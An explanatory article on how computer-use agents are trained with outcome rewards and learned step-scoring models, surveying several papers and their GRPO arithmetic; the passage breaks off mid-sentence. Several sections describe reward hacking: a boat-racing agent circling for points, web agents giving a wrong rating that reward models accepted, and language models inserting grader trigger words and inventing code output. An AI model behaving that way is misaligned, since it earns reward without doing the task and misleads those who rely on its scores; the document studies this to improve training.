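# Learned step rewards for training computer-use agents, and how agents come to exploit them

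## How computer-use agents are trained and where their reward comes from

A computer-use agent is an AI model that carries out tasks in web, desktop or mobile software through the graphical interface. It receives a screenshot and responds by clicking, scrolling or typing. Most agents begin as general vision-language models, which read both images and text. Developers first train them to imitate recorded demonstrations. Increasingly, they then use online reinforcement learning, in which the current version of the agent attempts tasks in the software and learns from those attempts.

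Reinforcement learning needs a reward, a number that is higher when the agent behaves better. A chess program gets this number from the rules of chess, but office software has no built-in score, and often researchers can only check whether the agent had finished the task by the end. Some therefore train a second model to score every step, and use its scores as the reward. Accurate scores can speed up learning a great deal, but an agent trained to maximise the model's scores may learn to get high scores without doing the task.

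### One task from instruction to verdict

One task in *OSWorld-MCP* (2025), a benchmark of desktop tasks, is to copy the "Revenue" column of a spreadsheet in LibreOffice Calc, with its header, to a new sheet named "Sheet2". The agent gets the instruction and a screenshot. It writes a few sentences of reasoning (find the column, select all of it, copy it) and issues one action, such as a click at pixel coordinates on the column's letter. The environment executes the click and returns a new screenshot, which should show the column highlighted. The agent reasons again, presses Ctrl+C and gets another screenshot. It continues this way to add a sheet, rename it, paste the column and save the file. A competent attempt might take ten actions, but an agent that misses small targets and opens the wrong menu can easily need thirty.

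*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a desktop environment in which the loop ends when the agent outputs DONE, outputs FAIL because it judges the task impossible, or reaches a step limit, set at 15 in the paper's experiments. A program then retrieves the finished spreadsheet file and tests it, giving 1 for success, 0 for failure and, on some tasks, a fraction for partial success. The full record of the attempt, with its screenshots, reasoning and actions, is a trajectory, and a single score for the whole trajectory is an outcome reward. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents*, a survey by Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026), gives 50 to 200 steps as the range for realistic tasks, so thirty is a moderate length.

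Training repeats this loop many thousands of times. *OpenWebRL* (2026) is a fairly typical recent pipeline for browser agents. It starts from a small general-purpose model, fine-tunes it on a few trajectories from a stronger model to teach it the basics of using a web page, then alternates between collecting attempts in live browsers and updating the model.

### What one verdict teaches

The usual update rule is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics problems. The agent attempts the same task several times, and the algorithm compares each attempt with the rest of the group. If R is the reward of one attempt, its advantage A is

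A = (R − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes the actions in an attempt more likely if the attempt's advantage, A, is positive and less likely if it is negative. The size of A sets the size of the update. The standard version also includes a penalty on KL divergence, which measures how far the trained policy (the agent's way of choosing actions) has moved from its starting model.

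Suppose the agent tries the Revenue task eight times and succeeds twice. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), about 0.433. Each success then has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each failure has −0.25 / 0.433, or about −0.58. Other results give other pushes:

| Successes out of eight | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
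| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

Training reinforces a success most strongly when it is the only one in its group of attempts. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats this as a bias of the method, because dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to tasks on which nearly all attempts agree. If the only "success" in a group is a scoring error, training reinforces the error just as strongly.

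When all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from some 240 steps. *SCA* (Yang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem for single clicks. If every sampled click misses its target, the group contains no relative signal, and a near miss gets the same reward as a click on the far side of the screen.

All-fail groups are common early in training. *WebRL* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports that the open model Llama-3.1-8B solved 4.8% of a set of web tasks before any training. If every attempt at every task had that chance of success, about two thirds of groups of eight attempts would contain no success. The true share would be higher because tasks differ in difficulty. An agent that always solves a few easy tasks and never solves the others learns nothing from either kind. This is one reason developers begin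 with imitation.

Even when a group contains both successes and failures, an outcome reward doesn't separate the good actions from the bad ones within an attempt. GRPO uses it to assign the same advantage to every token the agent produced in that attempt (*A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques*, 2025). If the agent selects the right column, creates the sheet, names it correctly and then pastes over the wrong cells, the correct steps get −0.58 along with the mistake. In a successful attempt, a pointless detour through the Format menu gets +1.73. Working out which actions deserve credit or blame is called the credit assignment problem. *SOLAR-RL* (2026) argues that a single outcome reward cannot solve this problem on long tasks. Its method looks for the point where an attempt went wrong and assigns credit backwards from there.

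The outcome reward is still right on average. Selecting the right column will appear more often in successes than in failures, and over enough groups the effect of useless detours should average out. But this takes many attempts, and real software is slow. Hu and colleagues estimate that one step takes half a second to two seconds, so eight attempts of thirty steps, run one after another, take two to eight minutes and yield eight yes-or-no answers. *ClawGUI* (2026) lists sparse reward, credit assignment and the cost of infrastructure as persistent difficulties in online training, but also cites several systems in which such training brought consistent gains over imitation.

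### Four sources of reward

The most direct source of reward is an execution check, a program that inspects the final state of the software. In OSWorld, one function extracts the relevant evidence, such as the modified spreadsheet, and another compares it with what the task required. The benchmark's 369 tasks needed 134 different evaluation functions, and Xie and colleagues estimate that writing and examining the evaluation for each task took a graduate student about two hours. At that rate, checks for 1,000 tasks would take about 2,000 hours, and Qi and colleagues considered roughly 1,000 demonstrated web tasks far too few to train a strong agent. After more than 400 further hours of corrections, Xie and colleagues still expected that more testing would turn up wrong passes and wrong failures.

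Another method compares each of the agent's actions with a reference action from a recorded human demonstration. It gives a score at every step and needs no running software, but it penalizes valid alternatives, such as copying through the right-click menu when the human pressed Ctrl+C. In *Autonomous Evaluation and Refinement of Digital Agents*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that these scores can be badly misleading. On a sample of Android tasks, the larger of two versions of an agent matched the human actions better than the smaller one, yet completed almost no tasks. About 36% of the human demonstrations they examined had themselves failed.

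A trajectory judge is a model that assesses whether an attempt completed the task. Its big advantage over execution checks is that developers can apply it to any task they can put into words. However, its verdict depends on its input. A judge given only the last screenshot of the Revenue task cannot determine whether the agent saved the file, or whether the copied column continues correctly below the edge of the window.

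A trajectory judge only extends scoring to tasks that an execution check can't cover, since both usually give one score at the end. A process reward model (PRM) instead scores individual actions, producing step rewards. The per-step evaluator of Pan and colleagues classified each action as completing the task, making progress or contributing nothing. *Learn How to Act from Your Own Interactions* (2026) describes a later system, ProgRM, which predicts at each step how far the task has progressed. GRPO can use such scores directly. In its process version, the advantage at any point in an attempt is the sum of the normalised rewards for the steps that follow. Eight failed attempts at the Revenue task then no longer score the same, because those that selected the right column score higher than those that did not.

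Step rewards are difficult to get right because they are partly predictions. Whether the agent was right to open a certain menu may depend on something it read ten screens earlier, or on what it does next. A PRM often has to estimate the value of a step without the result that an execution check can use.

### Proxy reward and true reward

The proxy reward is the score that training maximises, and the true reward is the success that the designers want. All four sources supply proxies. Even an execution check for the Revenue task might compare "Sheet2" with the expected column without checking whether the agent had damaged the original sheet. Reward hacking is behaviour that earns proxy reward without doing the intended task. In over-optimisation, further training raises the proxy reward while the true reward stalls or falls. Researchers have plotted this pattern as curves for learned rewards.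 It can happen without any single behaviour that an observer would recognise as a hack.

The standard example of an agent exploiting its reward comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), in which Jack Clark and Dario Amodei describe an agent they trained on the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. People play it to finish the race, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, and the researchers assumed that the points would reflect progress in the race. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets just as they reappeared. Although its boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the track, the agent scored on average 20% higher than human players.

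The targets in the boat example worked as step rewards. DeepMind (2020) uses the example to illustrate that step rewards can change which behaviour is best unless they are "potential-based". A potential-based reward gives each step the change in some measure φ of the situation, φ(after) − φ(before). An agent that circles back to where it started gains nothing, because the increases and decreases cancel. Points for targets don't have this property, and neither does a PRM that simply grades each action on its merits. The boat's designers had a fixed scoring rule they could read, but a learned reward's rule is inside a neural network, so its mistakes are found only when a person or an agent runs into them.

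### The first learned evaluators

Models were first used as evaluators in agent training in 2024, when agents were far weaker than they are now. Pan and colleagues prompted existing models to judge agents' attempts, and their best evaluators agreed with hand-written tests on 82.1% of web tasks and with human judges on 92.9% of Android attempts. They then used an evaluator to select the useful steps from an agent's own attempts and trained the agent to imitate them. On 52 iPhone tasks, this raised the number of successes from 8 to 14, compared with 11 when the agent imitated its attempts unfiltered. The test was small, and the agent had little chance to find the evaluator's errors because it only imitated a fixed batch of attempts. Hu and colleagues report that DigiRL, also from 2024, prepared an agent on recorded data and then trained it online, with a vision-language model judging whether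 each attempt had succeeded. The agent reached 67.2% on Android tasks.

In WebRL, Qi and colleagues trained the judge as well. It read the instruction, the list of past actions and the final web page, and gave a reward of 1 if it assigned "YES" a higher probability than "NO". Its training labels came from execution checks, so in effect it extended those checks to new tasks that had none. Llama-3.1-8B's success rate on the 165 test tasks rose from 4.8% to 42.4%. Imitation alone brought it to 20.6%, so reinforcement learning accounted for a little over half of the gain. The reward still came only at the end, and Qi and colleagues noted that a late error could make a correct earlier step look bad.

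DigiRL and WebRL both rewarded whole attempts. Researchers have since built many models that score single steps (PRMs), and training methods differ in whether and how they use these scores. Some methods, including PRO-CUA, train on step scores alone, so a PRM replaces the final verdict on the attempt. Others add step scores to that verdict. *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (Shang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) supplements GRPO's outcome advantage with scores for single actions and for groups of actions that share a subgoal. Still others reward only the outcome. *WebAgent-R1* (Wei, Yao and colleagues, 2025) trained web agents using only a binary signal of task success.

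## The case for training on step scores alone

An outcome reward penalizes every action in a failed attempt equally, even the correct ones. *PRO-CUA* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes scoring each action separately and leaving the attempt's final success or failure out of the reward.

They argue, in part, that whole attempts are a poor unit to learn from. A failed attempt at the Revenue task may contain eight good steps and one bad paste, and a method that learns only from successes discards all nine. Successful attempts can also contain bad steps. *WebSTAR* (He, Chawla and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper with the same first author, collected 13,338 successful attempts by OpenAI's computer-use model and used another model, o4-mini, to grade the steps. o4-mini judged fewer than half of the steps correct. An agent that imitated only those steps solved 39.6% of tasks on WebVoyager,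 a benchmark that uses live websites, while one that imitated all the steps solved 29.9%, despite having twice as much data.

Comparing each action with a recorded one would also give a score per step, but it penalises valid alternatives. *GUI-Libra* (2026) calls such rewards only partially verifiable. The recording also has to come from a successful attempt. It has no reference action for the unusual states an agent reaches through its own mistakes, such as a website that has stopped responding, and the agent needs practice in those states.

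Live software is also slow and hard to rewind. *PROGRM* (2025), which introduced the progress-predicting ProgRM, notes that graphical environments often lack a fast way to restore an earlier state. To try eight alternative actions from the same screen, an agent might have to replay the whole attempt eight times, whereas a PRM can score all eight from one stored screenshot.

### How PRO-CUA trains an agent

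PRO-CUA alternates between two stages for ten rounds. In the first stage, the current agent attempts 256 tasks on live websites, taking at most 20 steps on each. It samples more varied actions so that it explores. At every step, the system stores the instruction, the agent's earlier reasoning and actions, and the latest screenshot as a state. Agents that get stuck on a page produce many near-identical states, so the system keeps only attempts in which the agent stopped and gave an answer within the step limit, even if the answer was wrong.

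The second stage uses the stored states instead of the live websites. For each state, the agent generates several new candidate actions, each with its own reasoning. The system executes none of them, and the action the agent took during the live attempt isn't used in the scoring. A PRM receives the instruction, the action history, one candidate and the screenshot, with a red mark where the candidate's click would land. It is prompted to predict what the action would do, consider alternatives and decide whether the action is correct. The reward is 1 if the PRM judges the action correct and 0 otherwise. GRPO then compares the candidates for that state and updates the agent, which returns to the live websites for the next round.

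Scoring actions without executing them saves a lot of time. If the agent attempts each task once, a round yields up to 5,120 states and, with eight candidates per state, about 41,000 actions to score. At half a second to two seconds per step, executing them one after another would take 6 to 23 hours, not counting the time to restore each state first.

This design relies heavily on the PRM. In the process version of GRPO, an action's advantage includes the scores of the steps that follow it. In PRO-CUA, every state forms its own group, so the advantage depends only on the PRM's score for that action. If a click will cause trouble five steps later, the PRM has to predict that from the current screen.

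### One group of eight candidates

He and colleagues do not state how many candidates they sampled per state, so we assume eight. They trained only on websites, but the arithmetic is the same for the Revenue task. Suppose the agent has selected the column and pressed Ctrl+C, and now needs a new sheet. A reference reward accepts only the action in a recorded attempt, which used the plus button beside the sheet tabs, whereas an accurate PRM accepts any action that leads to a new sheet.

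| Candidate action | Candidates | Advantage with reference reward | Advantage with PRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click the plus button | 3 | +1.29 | +0.77 |
| Open the Sheet menu | 1 | −0.77 | +0.77 |
| Right-click the sheet's tab | 1 | −0.77 | +0.77 |
| Press Ctrl+V in the original sheet | 2 | −0.77 | −1.29 |
| Click an unrelated toolbar icon | 1 | −0.77 | −1.29 |

The PRM accepts five of the eight candidates, so the mean is 0.625 and the standard deviation is √(0.625 × 0.375), about 0.484. Each accepted candidate has an advantage of 0.375 / 0.484, or +0.77, and each rejected one has −0.625 / 0.484, or −1.29. The reference reward discourages the menu and the right-click as strongly as the useless paste, while the PRM reinforces all three routes to a new sheet.

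As with whole attempts, the agent learns nothing from a group with identical scores, and training reinforces a lone success most strongly. He et al. see this as a self-adjusting curriculum, because easy states drop out and training concentrates on states where the agent usually goes wrong.

### What the PRO-CUA experiments found

Starting from two small open models, Qwen3-VL-4B and Qwen3-VL-8B, He and colleagues compared PRO-CUA with two baselines that used the same iterative scheme. The imitation baseline trained the agent to copy its own successful attempts. The rule-based baseline ran GRPO on states from successful attempts and rewarded candidate actions that matched the action taken there. A match required the same type of action, with any click inside the same element and any typed text similar. GPT-5 reviewed each test attempt and its screenshots to judge whether the attempt had succeeded.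 The table gives success rates in percent.

| Agent | WebVoyager | Mind2Web-Live | Online-Mind2Web |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, untrained | 27.5 | 18.1 | 16.7 |
| 4B, imitation | 29.7 | 26.4 | 23.7 |
| 4B, rule-based | 34.7 | 27.8 | 29.9 |
| 4B, PRO-CUA | 42.4 | 34.7 | 28.8 |
| 8B, untrained | 25.6 | 20.8 | 12.2 |
| 8B, imitation | 31.8 | 23.6 | 26.9 |
| 8B, rule-based | 33.8 | 25.0 | 26.2 |
| 8B, PRO-CUA | 43.2 | 30.6 | 28.2 |

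PRO-CUA beat the rule-based baseline in five of the six comparisons. The exception was the 4B agent on Online-Mind2Web, which scored 28.8% against the baseline's 29.9%, so the paper's description of the improvement as consistent is a little too strong. The lead was largest on WebVoyager, from which the training tasks were derived, and much smaller for the 8B agent on Online-Mind2Web. Some of the gain may therefore be specific to the kinds of website the agents trained on.

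He and colleagues also compared agents that differed only in the source of their reward. All of them trained on the same states from successful attempts, where the rule-based reward should be at its best. The rule-based agent reached 34.7% on WebVoyager, while agents trained with PRMs reached 36.6% with Qwen3-VL-4B as the PRM and 36.8% with GPT-5-mini. Swapping the reward added only about two points. The full 4B system reached 42.4%, so most of its lead over the rule-based agent appeared once states from failed attempts were included. This fits the claim that failures contain useful material, but the full system also trained on more data, which might have helped regardless of its source.

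Neither baseline in the experiments is an agent trained by online reinforcement learning on the outcome alone. That comparison matters most to the case for step scores alone, because without it the results can't show that training on step scores works better than training on the outcome.

The final scores also depend on a model's judgment. GPT-5 could see what happened after each action, which the PRM could not, so it had a chance to catch the PRM's mistakes. But GPT-5-mini belongs to the same family and may make some of the same mistakes as GPT-5. The paper does not state which PRM trained the agents in the main results.

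### Other ways to build a PRM

PRO-CUA's PRMs are general-purpose models with a grading prompt. Other researchers have trained models specifically to grade steps, and two of these projects did compare step scores with an outcome reward in online training.

In *GUI-Shepherd* (Chen, Ji and colleagues, 2025), human annotators marked 52,000 actions on Android devices as right or wrong for the task, and GPT-4o added written explanations. The PRM trained on this data supplied the reward for online training with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an older method than GRPO that trains a second network to estimate how much reward will follow from each state. The agent got the PRM's score at every step, plus a reward for correctly formatted output. PPO also gives an action credit for the scores of later steps, so the PRM's score for each action did not have to reflect all of that action's later effects.

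Training on step scores alone raised the agent's success rate on the 116 AndroidWorld tasks from 32.8% to 40.5%. The same algorithm with an execution check as its outcome reward reached 37.0%. This is the most direct evidence for training on step scores alone, because both agents were trained with the same algorithm and were scored by programs rather than a learned judge.

The evidence is still thin, because the difference comes to four tasks. Half of the PRM's training data also came from AndroidWorld, so human judgments about the test environment influenced only one of the agents. Chen and colleagues also used the PRM without training the agent, having it pick the best of three candidate actions at each step, which gave 37.9%. They then used it for offline GRPO on recorded Android screens, which slightly improved the agent's choice of action.

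ProgRM expresses progress as a number from 0 to 1. Its training labels need no human annotator. An algorithm collects successful attempts at the same task, groups similar ones and extracts the longest sequence of actions that each group shares. If the shared sequence has five actions, an attempt that has reached the third gets a label of 0.6 and keeps it until it reaches the fourth. A second version takes its labels from milestones built into the test environment, which ordinary software doesn't have.

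The reward for each step is the change in predicted progress, which makes it potential-based. The rewards over a whole attempt therefore add up to the final prediction minus the first, so the agent learns to reach situations that the model scores as nearly complete, whether or not they are.

*PROGRM* reports online training on tasks in the Android app of WikiHow, a website of how-to articles. An agent trained with a learned outcome model succeeded on 58.7% of 150 test tasks. ProgRM with automatic labels reached 59.3%, one more task. ProgRM with built-in milestones reached 62.0%, and 67.3% after about 50% more training. Better progress labels evidently helped, but the version with automatic labels, which a developer could apply to new software, barely beat the outcome model.

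Kim, Chae and colleagues (2025), in *Web-Shepherd*, built a PRM that scores actions against a checklist. It turns the instruction into a short list of subgoals, which for the Revenue task might include "Sheet2 exists" and "the column is in Sheet2". For each subgoal, it adds the probability that the subgoal is done to half the probability that it is in progress. The action's score is the average of these sums.

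Kim and colleagues used these scores only to choose and refine actions. The agent proposed five actions at each step and executed the one with the highest score, which raised GPT-4o-mini's success rate on 165 web tasks from 23.6% to 34.5%. When GPT-4o-mini itself scored the actions, the rate was 24.2%. They scored actions before execution because an agent that buys the wrong plane ticket may not be able to return it. They left reinforcement learning to future work because of the computing it would need.

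StepRM, the PRM in WebSTAR, was made by distillation, which trains a small model to reproduce a larger one's judgments. It learned from 200,000 steps that o4-mini had scored from 0 to 10. In WebSTAR, He and colleagues used StepRM only to filter data for imitation. A 7B agent reached 35.4% on WebVoyager when trained on steps selected by StepRM, 38.4% on steps selected by o4-mini, and 27.0% without step selection. Distillation makes it affordable to score every step, but the small model can also learn the larger one's mistakes.

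Step scores have helped agents in several roles, but success in one role doesn't guarantee success in another. When a PRM filters a fixed dataset or picks among five actions, the agent isn't changing in response to its scores. In online training, the agent shifts every round towards whatever the PRM accepts. This issue isn't limited to PRO-CUA, since *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) lists several more PRMs as sources of reward for online training, including those of SEAgent and GUI-OWL.

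### Which errors cancel within a group

He and colleagues argue that PRO-CUA can tolerate an inaccurate PRM. When a PRM chooses the action to execute, one bad choice can ruin the attempt. But in training, GRPO only needs the PRM to separate better candidates from worse ones within a group, and each update combines many groups. As evidence, they compare two PRMs. GPT-5-mini gave an average reward of about 0.5 and the more lenient Qwen3-VL-4B averaged above 0.7, yet the agents trained with them scored only 0.2 points apart.

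The tolerance matters because even proprietary models are poor judges of single steps, according to He and colleagues, who cite *CUARewardBench* (2025), a benchmark for reward models.

The argument holds for leniency that has nothing to do with the particular action. If a PRM added 0.2 to every score, the group mean would rise by 0.2 as well and no advantage would change. With scores of 0 and 1, leniency takes the form of wrong acceptances. Let FP be the probability that the PRM accepts a bad action and FN the probability that it rejects a good one. If nothing else about the action affects these probabilities, good actions score 1 − FN on average and bad ones score FP. The gap between them is

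J = 1 − FP − FN

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of errors in automatic graders, describes how these errors affect GRPO. Subtracting the group mean removes FP and leaves the correct signal multiplied by J. Dividing by the standard deviation then rescales it again. As long as J is positive, training still pushes in the right direction on average.

In the earlier group of eight, with five good candidates and three bad ones, a lenient PRM might accept 90% of good actions and 40% of bad ones, while a strict PRM might accept 70% and 20%. Their average scores would be 0.71 and 0.51, close to the averages in PRO-CUA, but J would be 0.5 for both. With either PRM, a good candidate would score on average 0.19 above the group mean and a bad one 0.31 below it. Two PRMs can therefore differ a lot in strictness and still give the agent the same training signal on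 average.

Training can still work despite a lot of such noise. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which researchers flipped the rewards for 40% of mathematics questions. The model still reached 72.0% on a standard test, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards, although a different model collapsed when they flipped 30%. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) notes that such studies treat errors as random, whereas the errors of deployed graders persist from one attempt to the next.

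The WebSTAR data suggest that a PRM's errors persist too. A human check of 100 steps found 52 acceptable. The PRM, o4-mini, rejected 16 of those 52 and accepted 11 of the other 48, so FN is about 31%, FP about 23% and J about 0.46. If the errors were random, slightly less than half of the signal would remain.

When He and colleagues asked o4-mini to score 230 steps five times each, its scores varied by only 0.81 points on the ten-point scale. They present this as a sign of reliability, and it is, but it also means that scoring a step again will usually repeat any mistake in the first score. Such mistakes can still average out across different states if they are unrelated.

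Some of these errors come from scoring exploratory steps too harshly. In the WebSTAR check, this was the main source of disagreement between o4-mini and the human. Kim and colleagues found that Web-Shepherd sometimes gave a low score to a scroll that would have revealed the needed information. In PRO-CUA, He and colleagues suggest that GPT-5-mini may have been strict because it penalised valid exploration. Their prompt probably encourages this, since it tells the PRM to reject an action if a strictly better alternative exists. In the Revenue example, a PRM given this prompt might reject opening the Sheet menu because the plus button saves a click.

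An error tied to a feature of the action does not average out. Suppose the PRM approves any paste at this point because the task mentions copying a column to another sheet. It now accepts seven of the eight candidates. The two useless pastes get an advantage of +0.38, the same as the good actions, and the unrelated click gets −2.65. Training makes pasting too early more likely, so more candidates in the next round will do it. Once the PRM accepts all eight candidates, every advantage is zero and the reward cannot correct the error. Adding candidates and rounds reinforces this kind of error, even though it reduces the effect of random ones.

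Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested the difference directly in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* by training language models to add and subtract decimals with a grader whose errors they controlled. Random errors mostly slowed learning. So did rejecting correct answers in one format, because the model could switch to a format the grader accepted. A computer-use agent may not be able to make a similar switch when the PRM rejects exploration, since some tasks require it to explore.

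Wrong acceptances did more damage. Gupta and Joshi report that when the grader accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. When the word was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct grader. Besides inserting the word, the models had begun to write code-like text and make up its output.

Egashira and colleagues found that the grader's initial error rate didn't predict these outcomes. According to Gupta and Joshi, the damage depended on how often the model already produced the trigger and how much reward it gained by doing so. A trigger that worked only half the time didn't cause this damage.

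Comparison within a group gives no protection once the exploit is common. In an experiment in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), 56.2% of the answers the grader accepted from the starting model were exploits. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the grader accepted 99.4% of answers, up from 69.5%, while the share of correct answers fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. All five runs showed the same pattern.

PRO-CUA did not collapse like this. Its success rates rose according to a judge that had access to the results of the agent's actions, so any systematic errors in its PRMs did not dominate training over ten rounds. But the comparison of the two PRMs is weak evidence that training tolerates other kinds of PRM error. It shows that a difference in strictness did little harm, and both PRMs may have made similar systematic errors because they worked from the same kind of input.

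Such errors likely arise in part because the PRM never observes an action's result. If a button looks right but leads to a login page, the PRM may accept the click every time. The next live round will record the login page as a new state, but the click that led there receives no penalty. *GUI-PRA* (2025) tries to reduce perception errors by having the PRM inspect relevant parts of the interface before it scores. This raised success on AndroidWorld by an average of 5.0 points over standard PRMs, though closer inspection of the current screen can't reveal everything a click will do.

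ProgRM gives a small example from actual agent training. Some WikiHow tasks required the agent to give an article a thumbs-up, but after online training agents sometimes gave a thumbs-down, and the reward models had scored some of these results highly. On tasks with such in-page operations, imitation alone had reached 84.3%. Online training lowered this to 78.4% with the outcome model and 82.4% with the automatically labelled ProgRM. It raised it to 88.2% with the ProgRM trained on built-in milestones, which wrongly accepted far fewer failed attempts.

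## The case for adding step scores to an outcome reward

In the WikiHow example, a program that checked the article's rating would have given no reward for a thumbs-down, no matter how highly a PRM scored it. Some researchers add step scores to a reward based on this kind of check. The check determines whether an attempt succeeded, and the step scores are needed only to divide the credit among its actions.

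Work on mathematics problems offers one reason to keep the outcome in the reward. In *PRPO*, Ding, Lv and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on step scores alone, and its answers grew shorter until they were meaningless strings. They suspect that low scores for early steps made the model less likely to produce the openings of solutions, and that high scores for later steps could not make up for this. When they combined step scores with the outcome, a smaller model solved 64.4% of a standard set of problems, compared with 61.2% for the outcome alone. PRO-CUA and GUI-Shepherd used step scores alone without such a collapse, so computer-use agents don't necessarily share the problem.

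### How adaptive-group process rewards work

PRO-CUA's PRM scores a click before the software has responded to it. Shang and colleagues wait until the attempt is over, so their PRM can also use what happened next. It then has to find the relevant evidence in a long record, and a fixed window of five screenshots can miss it. Their method therefore divides the attempt according to what the agent was trying to do. One model, Qwen3.6-27B, carries out every stage, with a different prompt for each:

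1. It reads the instruction and the agent's written reasoning, and splits the attempt into consecutive subgoal groups. The Revenue task might give "copy the column", "create Sheet2" and "paste and save".
2. For each subgoal group, it writes a short reference, which covers the state the task requires, the constraints to check and a sensible way to get there. Other valid routes remain acceptable.
3. It gives each action two labels, one for whether the action had its intended effect and one for how much it helped the subgoal. A fixed table turns the labels into a score. A completed action gets 1.0 if it was a milestone, 0.8 if it was useful and efficient, 0.6 if it was useful but inefficient, 0.4 if it was exploratory, 0.2 if it was redundant and 0 if it was harmful. A failed action always gets 0.
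4. It scores each subgoal group from the same table, according to whether the agent completed the subgoal and whether this helped the whole task.
5. It reviews these group scores with the full sequence of subgoals in view, and can revise them.

The step reward then combines the action's score with the revised score of its subgoal group:

r = r_act × [ε + (1 − ε) × r_group]

Shang and colleagues set ε to 0.1. Suppose the agent clicks the plus button to add a sheet, and the click scores 0.8. The agent creates and names the sheet in a roundabout way, so the subgoal group scores 0.6. The click's reward is then 0.8 × [0.1 + 0.9 × 0.6] = 0.512. If the whole subgoal had been harmful and scored 0, the click's reward would have been 0.08. An action that scores 0 gets no reward, whatever its group scores.

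In one Chrome attempt, the agent was supposed to turn on the "Do Not Track" setting but never found it. The PRM still gave credit for opening the settings and the privacy page, but gave 0 to the final action, which declared the task done.

The outcome enters when GRPO updates the agent. The advantage of each step is

A = A_outcome + α × A_step

where A_outcome is the usual GRPO advantage of the whole attempt. A_step is the step's reward minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation, with both taken over every step of all eight attempts at the task. Shang and colleagues set α to 0.5. Suppose the step rewards have a mean of 0.35 and a standard deviation of 0.25. The click with reward 0.512 then has an A_step of 0.65, which adds 0.32 to its advantage. If two of the eight attempts succeed, its advantage is 1.73 + 0.32 = +2.06 in a success and −0.58 + 0.32 = −0.25 in a failure. Training still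 discourages this useful click in a failed attempt, but less than half as strongly as before.

### What the OSWorld runs found

Shang and colleagues trained UI-TARS-1.5-7B, an open computer-use model, separately on tasks in Chrome, LibreOffice Impress and LibreOffice Calc. They trained on 75 tasks and tested on all 140 OSWorld tasks for these applications, including the 75 used in training. Execution checks determined both the outcome reward and the test results. Scoring ran in the background and slowed collection only slightly, from 92.3 to 87.9 attempts per hour. The table gives the mean success rate over three test runs, in percent.

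| Agent | All 140 tasks | 75 training tasks | 65 held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 22.6 | 42.1 | 0.0 |
| Outcome only | 30.4 | 51.4 | 6.2 |
| Outcome and step scores | 34.5 | 56.4 | 9.2 |

Step scores added 4.1 points to the overall result, or about six tasks. Across three test runs, the standard deviation was 5.1 points for the outcome-only agent and 5.7 for the agent with step scores. If the runs were independent, the standard error of the difference is √(5.1²/3 + 5.7²/3), or about 4.4 points. The gain is smaller than that, so chance variation in testing could easily produce it. But the 11.9-point improvement over the untrained agent is more than three times its standard error.

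These standard deviations come from testing the same trained agents three times, so they also leave out how much the results might vary if the agents were trained again. But step scores helped in all three applications, by 6.4, 1.7 and 4.2 points, and each application had its own training run, which favours the method.

On the held-out tasks, the success rate rose from 6.2% to 9.2%, an increase from four solved tasks to six. Shang and colleagues trained the agent on tasks it could already solve within 32 attempts, so the held-out tasks were the harder ones it could not solve. The result is therefore weak evidence about performance on new tasks of ordinary difficulty.

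Other ways of scoring steps did less well. SeekJudge, another PRM, reached 31.4% overall with the same formula. On the Impress tasks, Shang and colleagues also replaced the subgoal groups with fixed windows of five screenshots. Success was 38.1% with fixed windows, 43.3% with subgoal groups and 41.6% with the outcome reward alone. These gaps are also within the noise, but they fit the idea that adding badly assigned step scores can be worse than using the outcome reward alone.

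### Milestones from successful attempts

Successful attempts can also show which steps matter. *Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents* (Zheng, Mo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called ADMIRE that uses these attempts. When the agent first completes a task, GPT-4o condenses the attempt into a short, ordered list of milestones. If a later success takes a better route, GPT-4o revises the list.

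A small text model compares the description of each action with the next milestone and counts a hit if their similarity exceeds 0.75. It agreed with human labels on 81.3% of 500 test pairs and took 11 seconds, while GPT-4o agreed on 85.4% and took 780 seconds. The comparison uses only text, so an action can count as a hit even if it had no effect on the screen.

ADMIRE credits steps differently in successful and failed attempts. In a successful attempt, only steps that hit a milestone earn a step reward, which equals their similarity score, so a detour through the Format menu earns nothing extra. In a failed attempt, every step earns a reward equal to the fraction of milestones the attempt reached, and a step that hits a milestone earns a bonus of half its similarity score. If an attempt at the Revenue task reaches three of four milestones and then fails, each step earns 0.75, plus any bonus.

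The total reward is the outcome reward plus λ times the milestone reward, minus a penalty for malformed actions. λ starts at 0.3 and shrinks by 1% per epoch. GRPO standardises this total across all steps of all attempts at the same task, whereas Shang and colleagues standardise the outcome and step scores separately. The difference matters when every attempt fails.

### Tracking objects through the attempt

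A milestone list can deny credit to an agent that finds a new route. *StainFlow* (Hao, Hao and colleagues, 2026) instead tracks the entities involved in a task, such as an app, a file or a value. A vision-language model lists these entities and looks for them in every screenshot. Each entity has a "stain concentration", which equals the model's confidence while the entity is visible. Once the entity disappears, its concentration falls by half at each step, or by a fifth for lasting context such as an open app. For example, if the model recognises a Revenue column with confidence 0.9, the column's concentration is 0.45 one step after it leaves the screen.

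A high or changing concentration marks a step as a candidate for real progress. The model then examines the candidate together with other screenshots involving the same entities, even if they come from a distant part of the attempt. If the step established something new, it becomes a key step. The reward is

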